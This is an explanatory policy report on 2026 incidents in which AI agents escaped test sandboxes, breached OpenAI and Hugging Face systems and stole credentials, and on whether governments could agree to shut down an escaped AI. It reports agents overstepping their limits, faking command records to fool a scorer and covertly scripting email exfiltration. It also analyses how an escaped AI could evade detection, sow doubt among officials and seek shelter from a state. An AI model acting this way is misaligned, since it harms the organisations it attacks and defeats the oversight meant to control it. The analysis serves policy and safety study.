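Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and both happened. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered, but the responders of 27 June knew about it and let the run continue. They seem to have treated the problem as faulty software, but repairing the software didn't stop the agents from looking for another way out.

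### Who noticed the attack

On 10 July, an agent found access credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, agents tricked a Hugging Face server into revealing some of its own credentials. By 16:07 they were running commands on the company's machines, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several of its clusters (groups of computers managed together).

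Hugging Face noticed the attack itself, using an AI system that sorts through security alerts. It could have noticed sooner, because several security tools had raised alerts that nobody connected or gave enough priority, according to the company's later account as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The agents' last action came at 14:14 on 13 July, about 58 hours after the first leak, once the security team had cut off their network access.

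The attack was already fading by then. Of about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, nearly 7,700 took place on 11 July and only about 1,100 on 13 July. Many agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. The 58 hours are therefore not a good measure of how fast Hugging Face could have stopped a determined attacker.

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but it still didn't know whose AI had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company had reported the attack to law enforcement but couldn't identify the model. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

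### How OpenAI found out

At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. Nobody connected the activity with Hugging Face at first. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials. Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory during its own investigation. The two companies had been investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

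The time from the first leak at Hugging Face to OpenAI's first attempt to stop the agents was

*199 hours to notice + 6 hours to act = 205 hours,*

or about eight and a half days. Noticing took about 97 per cent of it. Even this was partly luck, because the alert came from a fresh break-in at OpenAI. If the agents had done nothing after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the attack only when Hugging Face traced the address.

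The six-hour figure also covers only the time to the first stop. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using that family of models by 23 July, but it then found another saved version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Finding every copy took the company ten days, even though it owned the computers and wanted the models off.

It took four days from Hugging Face's disclosure to attribute the attack to OpenAI's agent, and both companies cooperated. A foreign developer might have responded more slowly or denied everything. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

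### Did the agents take over part of OpenAI?

In November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that OpenAI had "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". The Hindustan Times quoted him as saying that the agents escaped, broke into Hugging Face, then came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI.

OpenAI's report confirms that agents took over some of its computers. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux operating system to gain full control of a machine outside their sandbox and spread from there. Agents in a separate test gained administrator rights over a cluster. The report also lists 956 passwords, keys and other secrets that agents read that afternoon, after the alert and before anyone stopped the runs. These included credentials for the security-monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. Simon Willison, a software developer,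 quotes a similar account from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August.

According to the report, the incident affected systems used for research but not customers' data or OpenAI's products. OpenAI had to rebuild the whole compromised cluster, including its database and storage. The report gives no figure for the affected systems' share of the company's computing power, so it doesn't support describing them as "a large part of OpenAI".

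The phrase "came back" is also misleading because, as far as OpenAI's account shows, the models ran on its computers throughout and sent commands to other people's computers. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they had also broken into OpenAI's systems before they reached Hugging Face. Some of the agents of 19 July used a different model. They got in with key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, so ending the first agents' runs hadn't removed everything that made them dangerous.

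Wijk and colleagues can't confirm or correct any of this, because their investigation didn't cover OpenAI's infrastructure. The evidence for Russell's claim and the evidence that he exaggerated both come from OpenAI.

### The other incidents of 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations in incidents going back to April. By September it had disclosed four cases, which the Hindustan Times describes. All happened in tests where somebody had connected the models to the internet by mistake. An early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on somebody else's system after its attempts to abort failed. Opus 4.7 mistook a real business for the fictional target it was supposed to attack, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping, and Mythos 5 published a malicious software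 package that real systems installed.

*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, reports that agents tested by Britain's AI Security Institute also took unauthorised actions on the internet, in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately connected them to the internet, with the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off. One agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

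Two other cases took months to come out. On 10 September, Australia's government received a report of an incident on 18 June involving the Medicare portal. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May.

On 9 October, Anthropic described cases in which Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data it wasn't allowed to see, several of them during ordinary use. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, but isn't sure.

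In the table, a dash means that the accounts used here give no date.

| Incident | Happened | Noticed | Contained | Victim or government told | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach outside organisations | From April | – | – | – | 30 July | 3 to 4 months from the earliest case to publication |
| Google's incident | May | – | – | – | September | 3 to 5 months to confirmation |
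| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | – | – | 10 September | – | 84 days to tell the government |
| OpenAI's agents take over Artifactory | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July, for under three days | 6 July (the software's maker) | 5 August | 1 day to notice, 8 more to contain, 40 to publication |
| Attack on Hugging Face, as seen by the victim | 11–13 July | By 13 July | 13 July | Law enforcement, by 16 July | 16 July | About 2 days to notice and contain |
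| The same attack, as seen by OpenAI | 11–13 July | 19 July | 19–29 July | 20 July | 21 July | 8 days to notice, 6 hours to the first stop, 10 days to the last |
| OpenAI's agents take over a research cluster | 19 July | 19 July | From 19 July | OpenAI was the victim | 5 August | 6 hours from alert to first stop, 17 days to publication |
| AI Security Institute's tests | By 28 July | 28 July | 28 July | – | August | Under 1 hour to contain, 4 to 34 days to publication |
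| Claude's unauthorised actions | – | – | – | – | 9 October | Unknown |
| OpenAI agent's email scripts | A few weeks before publication | – | The agent never ran them | – | 18 November | A few weeks to publication |

### What the delays can show

The longest delays in the table are measured from an event to a report to the government or the public, so they don't show when the developer noticed. In the Medicare case, the developer might have been unaware of the incident for most of the 84 days, or might have known early and spent most of that time deciding what to say. Better monitoring would shorten the time to discovery, and a legal deadline would shorten the time between discovery and reporting.

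Either kind could ruin the rest of an emergency plan. In the earlier example, the developer reported the escape within 24 hours, and governments shut down the AI in 60 hours if they had prepared and 336 hours if they hadn't. If the report took 84 days instead, the totals would be about 86 days and 97 days, so years of preparation would save only 11 days. But a company that understood what had happened would probably report an escape much faster than an agent's misuse of a website.

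The cases where the dates of detection and containment are both known suggest that people act quickly once they take an alert seriously, but that a timely alert is of little use if they think the behaviour is harmless. The AI Security Institute responded in less than an hour and OpenAI in about six hours. The Artifactory break-in took eight days to contain after the first alert because the people who received it decided not to act.

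These incidents are a poor guide to how often ordinary agents misbehave, though they are more useful for judging how people respond when agents do. Most of the agents in these tests had unusually weak safeguards, and many had tasks they couldn't complete honestly. OpenAI later found that giving its models the instructions and software that its customers' models use could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

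The table also leaves out most incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported loss-of-control incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in total. Many were presumably minor. The count includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so the average delay for all incidents, including any still hidden, could be much longer.

### Whether monitoring has improved

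OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Stopping the runs then would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's new rule that staff pause by default when they are unsure about an alarm might have changed the decision of 27 June. The company is also building a circuit breaker that automatically ends tests if nobody responds. Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

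These changes should make a similar attack much easier to catch. But OpenAI's claim is about an incident it had already studied, and dangerous behaviour is easier to recognise after seeing it once. The company admits that it improved its searches for this behaviour in hindsight. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

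Security also competes with other work. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) quotes an OpenAI engineer as saying the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI may be less willing to do so once memories of July's events fade or a competitor moves ahead.

### An AI that tries not to be noticed

The July agents were easy to notice compared with an AI that was hiding. They crashed a service that OpenAI's staff relied on, sent tens of thousands of messages, and wrote out their plans in words. To see how much this matters, suppose that each action has one chance in 5,000 of causing an alarm that somebody follows up. The chance of at least one such alarm in *n* actions is

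*1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ.*

If each action had a one-in-5,000 chance of being noticed, an AI that took 17,600 actions, as at Hugging Face, would have about a 97 per cent chance of being caught. An AI that needed only 500 actions would have about a 10 per cent chance. The one-in-5,000 figure is invented, and some actions, such as creating an administrator account, are much easier to notice than others. A more skilful attacker could generally get the same result in fewer steps, and could spread them over months.

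The agents disguised their traffic so well that a simple search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes they found were all small, obvious tests, meant mainly to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that they missed more careful ones. OpenAI saw little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, but a misaligned superintelligence would have good reason to do so.

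Investigators also needed AI to understand what had happened. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which refused because they couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from somebody planning one. It switched to an open model on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have noticed any.

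## Whether governments would agree that an escaped AI exists and is dangerous

Political leaders facing an escaped AI would probably have less evidence and less time than Wijk and colleagues, who had OpenAI's cooperation and could read the agents' messages. The leaders would also have to make four separate judgements, with different people holding the evidence for each: that something is wrong, that an AI is behind it, that the AI is acting for itself and not for a person, and that the danger justifies severe measures.

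| Judgement | Evidence it needs | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong | Security alerts, odd payments, failing equipment | Companies that own the networks and machines |
| An AI is behind it | Logs of the attack, files and messages left behind | The victims, and developers who recognise their own model |
| The AI acts for itself | The AI's instructions and reasoning, and a record of who was running it | The developer or whoever rented the machines, and possibly nobody |
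| The danger justifies severe measures | What the AI can do, how far it has spread, what a shutdown would cost | Developers, utilities, hospitals and security agencies, each with a part |

Governments have little of the evidence that would show whether an AI had escaped and was dangerous, and many couldn't interpret it if they did. A United Nations panel of 40 scientists and other experts found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Most leaders would have to rely on what an American or Chinese company told them.

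It may be hardest to show that an AI is acting for itself. If a criminal steals a model and orders it to rob banks, the banks' logs could look the same as if the model had decided to do it on its own. A state caught spying could also claim that its AI had escaped. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could settle the question because it had the agents' instructions and could read their reasoning.

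Doubts about each judgement add up. Suppose an official is certain that something is wrong. She is 80 per cent sure that an AI is behind it, 70 per cent sure that such an AI would be acting for itself, and 60 per cent sure that it would then be very dangerous. Her confidence in the whole story is

*0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 34 per cent.*

She thinks every step is more likely than not, but her overall probability is still below the 40 per cent that would justify a national shutdown in the earlier example, though far above the 1 per cent that would justify isolating one data centre.

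### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND tested how officials might handle this kind of uncertainty by running an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, which brings together the American president's top security officials, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of whom had served at the most senior level. The other 33 were analysts, mainly from RAND.

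The story begins with a huge cyberattack on the United States. It hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The participants discuss what to recommend to the president. Their options include military action against a suspected state and a shutdown of digital systems.

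A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

Participants' preferred responses depended heavily on whom they suspected. The last column of this table is an inference, not a finding of the exercise.

| Suspected attacker | What participants favoured | What could go wrong if they were mistaken |
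|---|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war, and moving to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | A conflict with a country whose help they need, while the AI spreads |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition, preferably including China | Weeks spent looking for people who don't exist |
| A rogue AI | Rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks | Sharing information about their defences with the attacker |
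| Unknown | Protecting infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, planning how to disable dangerous robots | Mainly cost and disruption |

The participants saw that they couldn't prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so they wanted a much faster way to find out who was behind an attack and whether it was an accident. They were also more willing to act aggressively when they didn't know whether more attacks were coming. This is dangerous because the pressure to retaliate would be greatest at the start, when officials knew least about the attacker.

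Participants still found the decision hard after learning the truth in the second half. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so far. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They wanted to shut down the most dangerous systems first, but didn't know which systems those were or whether the government could shut them down. They also asked how the emergency measures would affect the economy and society. In two of the runs, they discussed what guidance to give the public and couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy robots that might be dangerous. Some thought the emergency might call for it, while others feared that people would destroy machines the country needed.

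The exercise is seriously limited as evidence of whether governments would agree, because the organisers told everyone after a week that a rogue AI was responsible. It shows what people might do with that knowledge, but not how they would get it or whether they would believe it. The attack also killed people and disrupted the whole country, so nobody had to argue that there was an emergency. A real committee would have much less evidence if an AI were quietly renting servers.

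RAND also chose many of the participants because they knew or cared about AI, so they may have accepted the idea of a rogue AI more readily than an ordinary cabinet would. None of them had to face voters, lobbyists or a falling stock market. All four groups played the American government, so the exercise can't show whether other governments would have accepted America's explanation. RAND planned further runs in which participants might be able to identify the attacker quickly, which would show how much their decisions depended on not knowing who the attacker was.

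### The political reaction in 2026

The incidents of 2026 tested real politicians, but under easier conditions than an escape would. OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so nobody had to argue about whether an AI was involved, and the attack was already over.

The UN panel issued its warning on 1 July, before that attack. It included only findings with broad scientific support, as co-chair Maria Ressa explained in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Even so, the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already don't, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. All 193 UN member states received the report.

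In late July, more than 1,000 employees of the main AI companies signed a petition for a way to slow AI development. The Straits Times reports that the debate grew much more intense on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His posts had more than 170 million views by 14 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for companies to slow down when their models approached dangerous capabilities, and to let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported common safety standards.

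President Trump rejected new guardrails on 14 September. He blamed a "conspiracy" for the public's hostility to data centres and its growing concern about advanced AI, and said only China was happy about it. On 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies, including Altman and Amodei. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relies on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits, but leaves room for later regulation. The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire their external auditors. In an emergency, auditors who already knew a company's systems could give the government a second opinion within hours.

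Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted much more. Their September proposal, described in ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), would also pause the development of advanced AI.

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats and outside groups expect to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that plans to use its contacts in industry and the intelligence community to assess the causes of future incidents. The caucus's work might help Congress understand an escape, but a caucus can't order a shutdown.

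By early December, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. That power would make broad agreement less important during an escape, because only the Secretary would have to be convinced, not a majority of Congress.

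### Agreement, division or habituation

The incidents seem to have produced a fair amount of agreement that AI is worrying. In a September poll cited by AP, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports a November exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The second figure is harder to interpret because it combines AI with data centres. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, and many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than escaped AIs.

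There was much less agreement about what to do. In early December, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. Sanders called for treating AI as a national emergency, while Trump saw the industry as essential to competing with other countries. Lawmakers hadn't decided whether federal rules should override state rules.

People also disagreed about what the incidents meant. Some commentators considered the Hugging Face attack a predictable engineering failure in agents trained hard to pass tests. Others answered that harmful behaviour is more worrying when it is predictable, because it will probably happen again. The Straits Times notes that critics often dismiss AI executives' warnings as marketing, or as a way to get regulation that suits their companies. This suspicion is reasonable, but it would be a problem in an emergency, because the same executives would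 have most of the evidence.

More evidence doesn't necessarily end such disputes. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 50 per cent chance of making a visible escape attempt in a given year, and a harmless AI has a 5 per cent chance of doing something that looks the same. A person who first thought the AI was misaligned with probability *p* should, after seeing an attempt, believe it with probability

*0.5p ÷ (0.5p + 0.05(1 − p)).*

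Someone who started at 10 per cent would now be 53 per cent sure, while someone who started at 0.1 per cent would be only 1 per cent sure. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same event, but they would disagree by more than they did before. They would need several more incidents to agree, and with an escaped AI they might not get them.

There is little sign yet that people have become used to the incidents. Interest lasted from July until the elections, and the proposed laws grew more detailed. But five months is a short time, and nobody outside the affected companies had to give up much. People might react differently to the twentieth incident, particularly if the first nineteen did no lasting harm.

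AI companies seem to expect that a worse incident would change politicians' minds. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying an Axios report, says the companies have been rehearsing for a rogue AI that damages banks, telecommunications or power supplies. The scenarios cover how to educate Congress after a major incident. If an AI were still loose, educating Congress would take up some of the time available to stop it.

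### Whether a developer would stop after catching its AI

A developer will often be the first to see an escape attempt, and it has a lot to lose by admitting what it saw. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argues in the Consistently Candid podcast episode *#14 Buck Shlegeris on AI control* that we shouldn't be confident that witnessing an escape attempt would persuade AI companies to stop using a dangerous model.

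A company might talk itself out of stopping. Its evidence might be a single transcript in which the AI tried to copy its own weights. An engineer could suggest that the AI had misunderstood its task or was imitating science fiction. The security team could block the route it used, which would make the problem look solved. Meanwhile, the model might be earning billions of dollars, and a competitor might be only weeks behind.

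OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 partly supports Shlegeris. Its staff let the run continue in June despite the warning signs, but OpenAI shut down the models involved after the attack on Hugging Face in July. These were research models, and OpenAI gave up much less by stopping them than it would have by withdrawing a product used by millions of people. Hugging Face, an outside victim, was also investigating the attack and had told the police. A company that caught an attempt internally could more easily keep quiet.

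One reply to Shlegeris is that a company rarely has to decide based on a single attempt. It can study the model it caught, try to provoke the same behaviour again and show the results to others. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta reviewed their own tests and reported breaches they hadn't known about. The employees' petition also suggests that managers who ignored a clear escape attempt might face a staff revolt.

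Some also worry that good monitoring could make the world complacent, because if companies catch every attempt at sabotage or escape early, the public never sees a frightening one. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, alarmed many people in 2023 by threatening users in public, which wouldn't have happened if testers had quietly fixed it first. Others doubt that letting AIs succeed at sabotage or escape could be safer. They seem right about a superintelligence, since a successful escape might convince everyone too late. Companies could avoid both problems by catching attempts early and publishing what they find, which is what mandatory reporting is supposed to achieve.

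### A comparison with COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic shows how long international recognition can take even when an organisation already exists to provide it. The World Health Organization received the first report of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its expert committee met in late January and couldn't agree that there was an international emergency. The committee met again a week later, and the organisation declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, 30 days after the first report. It called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, 71 days after the first report. The emergency declaration was the formal alarm, but many governments imposed strict measures only around the time the organisation called the outbreak a pandemic.

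The escaped AI in the earlier example starts with 100 chips. If it doubled them every two weeks, it would have about 440 after 30 days and 3,400 after 71. If it doubled them every two months, it would have about 140 after 30 days and 225 after 71, so the same delay would matter much less.

An escaped AI would be harder to recognise than the virus in some ways. Scientists published the virus's genome within two weeks of the first report, and laboratories anywhere could then develop a test and check for themselves. No similar test exists for an AI whose weights only its developer has. An AI might also forge test results, which a virus can't do. No organisation has the authority to declare an international AI emergency. The UN panel can publish assessments, but it warned in its release that evidence about AI may become clear only when it is too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific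 panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

Governments can act before a declaration, however. Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on the day of the first report of the COVID-19 outbreak. A country that suspected an escape could likewise inspect its own data centres without persuading anyone else, though the AI might still be running elsewhere.

The response to the Hugging Face attack was about as slow as the response to the virus. The White House accord came 70 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, and it was voluntary. Politicians would presumably have moved faster if the agents had still been attacking, though in early 2020 governments hesitated even while the virus was spreading and killing people.

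### How an AI could exploit doubt

An escaped AI would only need to keep enough officials unsure for long enough, even if it convinced no one that it was friendly. It could undermine whichever judgement was weakest. For example, it could make a break-in look like a fault, or leave traces that pointed to Chinese hackers. It could also flood investigators with false reports of other escapes, or send each minister an accurate account of how many people might die in a blackout.

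There is good evidence that AI can already be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

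The AIs moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

Most of this advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AIs replied almost immediately with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

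Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion to influence the people auditing it. Their experiments don't show how well this would work on a government. The participants were members of the public discussing ordinary policies, and they heard from only one side at a time. A minister would have advisers arguing against the AI, and would be more careful if she knew she was talking to it. But the AI might do better to persuade the advisers, or to pretend to be somebody else when writing to her.

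How much damage this does depends on how officials make decisions. Suppose nine officials must decide on a shutdown, and the AI has a 15 per cent chance of keeping each of them in doubt. If all nine have to agree, the chance that they order the shutdown is

*0.85⁹ ≈ 23 per cent.*

If five officials are enough, the chance is over 99 per cent. This assumes the AI has to fool each official separately, but one convincing forgery might fool them all. Still, a government that expects an opponent to spread doubt has a strong reason not to require unanimity.

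Officials could also hear evidence in person and accept only short written statements. The AI would then lose much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Officials would still need to know where the experts briefing them got their information, since some of it might have come from the AI.

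## What happens if a state shelters or allies with the AI

Even if officials in one country agree to shut down an escaped AI, another country may let it stay. Several scenarios written by forecasters include a deal between a government and an AI, and a government could have understandable reasons for making one.

A state that is told it is sheltering the AI may not believe the claim. In February 2003 the American secretary of state told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, and the governments that doubted him turned out to be right. If Washington tells a government that a dangerous AI is running in its data centres, that government might remember this, particularly if a shutdown would also ruin a company that competes with American ones.

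A state may want what the AI can offer. A government losing a war might accept weapon designs or copies of its enemy's email without asking many questions about their source. A poor country might accept cheap medicine and a plan for its economy.

A great power may be more afraid of its rivals than of the AI. Hendrycks and Khoja point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that Russia wouldn't feel safe just because America promised to use a superintelligence peacefully. Russia would presumably be as suspicious if America asked it to destroy a superintelligence running on Russian machines, since America might have kept a copy.

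Other governments would be willing to act but unable to. The machines might be in a region that a militia controls, or the police might have nobody who can recognise an AI model. Finally, the AI may already have influence over a government. If ministers get most of their advice from AI systems, those systems may tell them that the accusation is false.

| | What the government does | What the AI gains | What other countries could try |
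|---|---|---|---|
| Active alliance | Gives the AI chips, electricity and protection in return for help | An army, state secrets and a legal home | Outbidding the AI, or proving that it will betray its host |
| Toleration | Suspects that the AI is there and looks away | Time, and safety from foreign police | Evidence, money or sanctions |
| Incapacity | Wants to act but can't | The use of whatever machines are there | Sending engineers, inspectors or soldiers, with permission |

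Outsiders could easily confuse a government that can't find the machines running the AI with one that has a secret pact with it, because the second would also claim that it couldn't find them. One test is to offer foreign engineers to help with the search. A government that really can't find the machines has a good reason to accept, although it might refuse because it suspects the engineers of spying. Sanctions would be a bad response to a government that can't find the machines, since they would leave it even less able to act.

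### Why one refusal could lead to others

A country that shuts down its data centres bears the loss itself, but every country shares the benefit. Suppose each country would lose 10 units by shutting down and 100 if the AI won, and that the AI has a 5 per cent chance of winning if every country shuts down. If one country keeps its data centres running, the AI has a refuge and its chance rises to 20 per cent. Each further refuge adds only 5 percentage points, because the AI already has somewhere safe to run.

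If every other country complies, a country that refuses saves 10 units but adds 15 to its expected losses, so it does better to comply. Once another country has refused, refusing still saves 10 but adds only 5, so it does better to refuse too. The AI could set off these refusals by giving one country a gift worth only 6 units. That country would then come out 1 unit ahead by refusing, even while the rest complied, and each of the others would expect to lose 15.

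Full compliance can be unlikely even when every government is fairly reliable. If 20 states each have a 95 per cent chance of complying, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is

*0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 per cent.*

Real governments watch one another, though. Imagine that nine times out of ten the evidence is clear, and each state has a 99 per cent chance of complying. The rest of the time the great powers quarrel about it, and each state's chance falls to 59 per cent. Each state still complies 95 per cent of the time overall, but the chance that all 20 comply is now

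*0.9 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.1 × 0.59²⁰ ≈ 74 per cent.*

There would be a refuge less often, but when the great powers quarrelled, about eight states would refuse together.

Full compliance could also be impossible even when each state is likely to comply. Suppose exactly one of the 20 states will refuse, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each state then has a 95 per cent chance of complying, but there is no chance that all 20 will. An escaped AI would try to bring about something like this. It needs only one host, so it could save its best offer for whichever government was most tempted.

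### How many states have enough chips to matter

Most of the world's roughly 190 states have few advanced chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Heim and colleagues, 2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its sample of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The sample covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total, so the shares are rough. In the same year, researchers at Oxford University counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI.

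The number of states that have to agree therefore depends on what they are trying to do. If these shares are about right, America and China could by themselves deny an escaped AI most of the world's advanced computing. America may also have influence over some chips elsewhere, because its companies own many foreign data centres. On 16 November 2026 its Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times.

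Removing every copy would require many more governments to cooperate. If each of the 32 countries independently had a 95 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all of them would comply would be only 19 per cent. This estimate doesn't account for copies on small clusters elsewhere.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe similarly suggest, in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that the leading states and companies could form an "AI cartel" instead of waiting for a universal treaty. Their proposal addresses a different problem. Members would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, and companies would join to avoid losing access to profitable markets. A cartel that controlled most chips could also agree on emergency shutdowns without asking everybody, but it would have no power over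 a government that already had enough chips and didn't want to trade.

A state doesn't need many AI chips to shelter the AI. If the world has 20 million, a country with a thousandth of them has 20,000. That is twice the escaped AI's target in the earlier examples, and enough for about 300 of the 64-chip clusters that could each run many copies. With those chips, the AI could survive, give advice and hack other countries' systems, but it would struggle to train a successor while companies elsewhere had hundreds of times as much computing power.

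But those companies might not be allowed to use it. Suppose a refuge has 1 per cent of the world's AI chips, and every other country switches off 90 per cent of its own. The refuge's share of the chips still running rises to

*1 ÷ (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9 per cent.*

The more chips other governments shut down, the stronger the state sheltering the AI becomes by comparison, which gives those governments a reason to turn their chips back on. They could reduce this problem by leaving inspected data centres running and stopping the sheltering state from importing more chips.

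A country with almost no chips could still help the AI by giving it a laboratory, a bank or diplomats who would argue its case. If the AI needs somewhere to build weapons or robots, these might be more useful than another thousand chips.

### Safe havens for ransomware gangs

Governments have already tried to shut down computer operations that another state tolerates. Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's computers, encrypt the data and demand payment to unlock it. Many work from Russia, where the authorities have mostly left them alone as long as they attack foreigners. Some of their software stops running if the computer's language is set to Russian.

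After a gang disrupted a major American fuel pipeline in May 2021, President Biden raised the problem with President Putin in person that June. Russian police arrested members of one well-known gang, REvil, in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the cooperation collapsed.

Seven months might be far too long with an escaped AI. If it started with 100 chips and doubled them every two months, it would have about 1,100 by then, or more than 3 million if it doubled them every two weeks and could find that many. The arrests do show that a host can act when it wants to, but also that its decision may depend on an unrelated quarrel.

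Police can do a fair amount without the host state's help. In February 2024, agencies from ten countries seized 34 servers belonging to another gang, LockBit. The gang was back online within a week, but its reputation was badly damaged. Its alleged leader, whom Britain and America named that May, remained in Russia.

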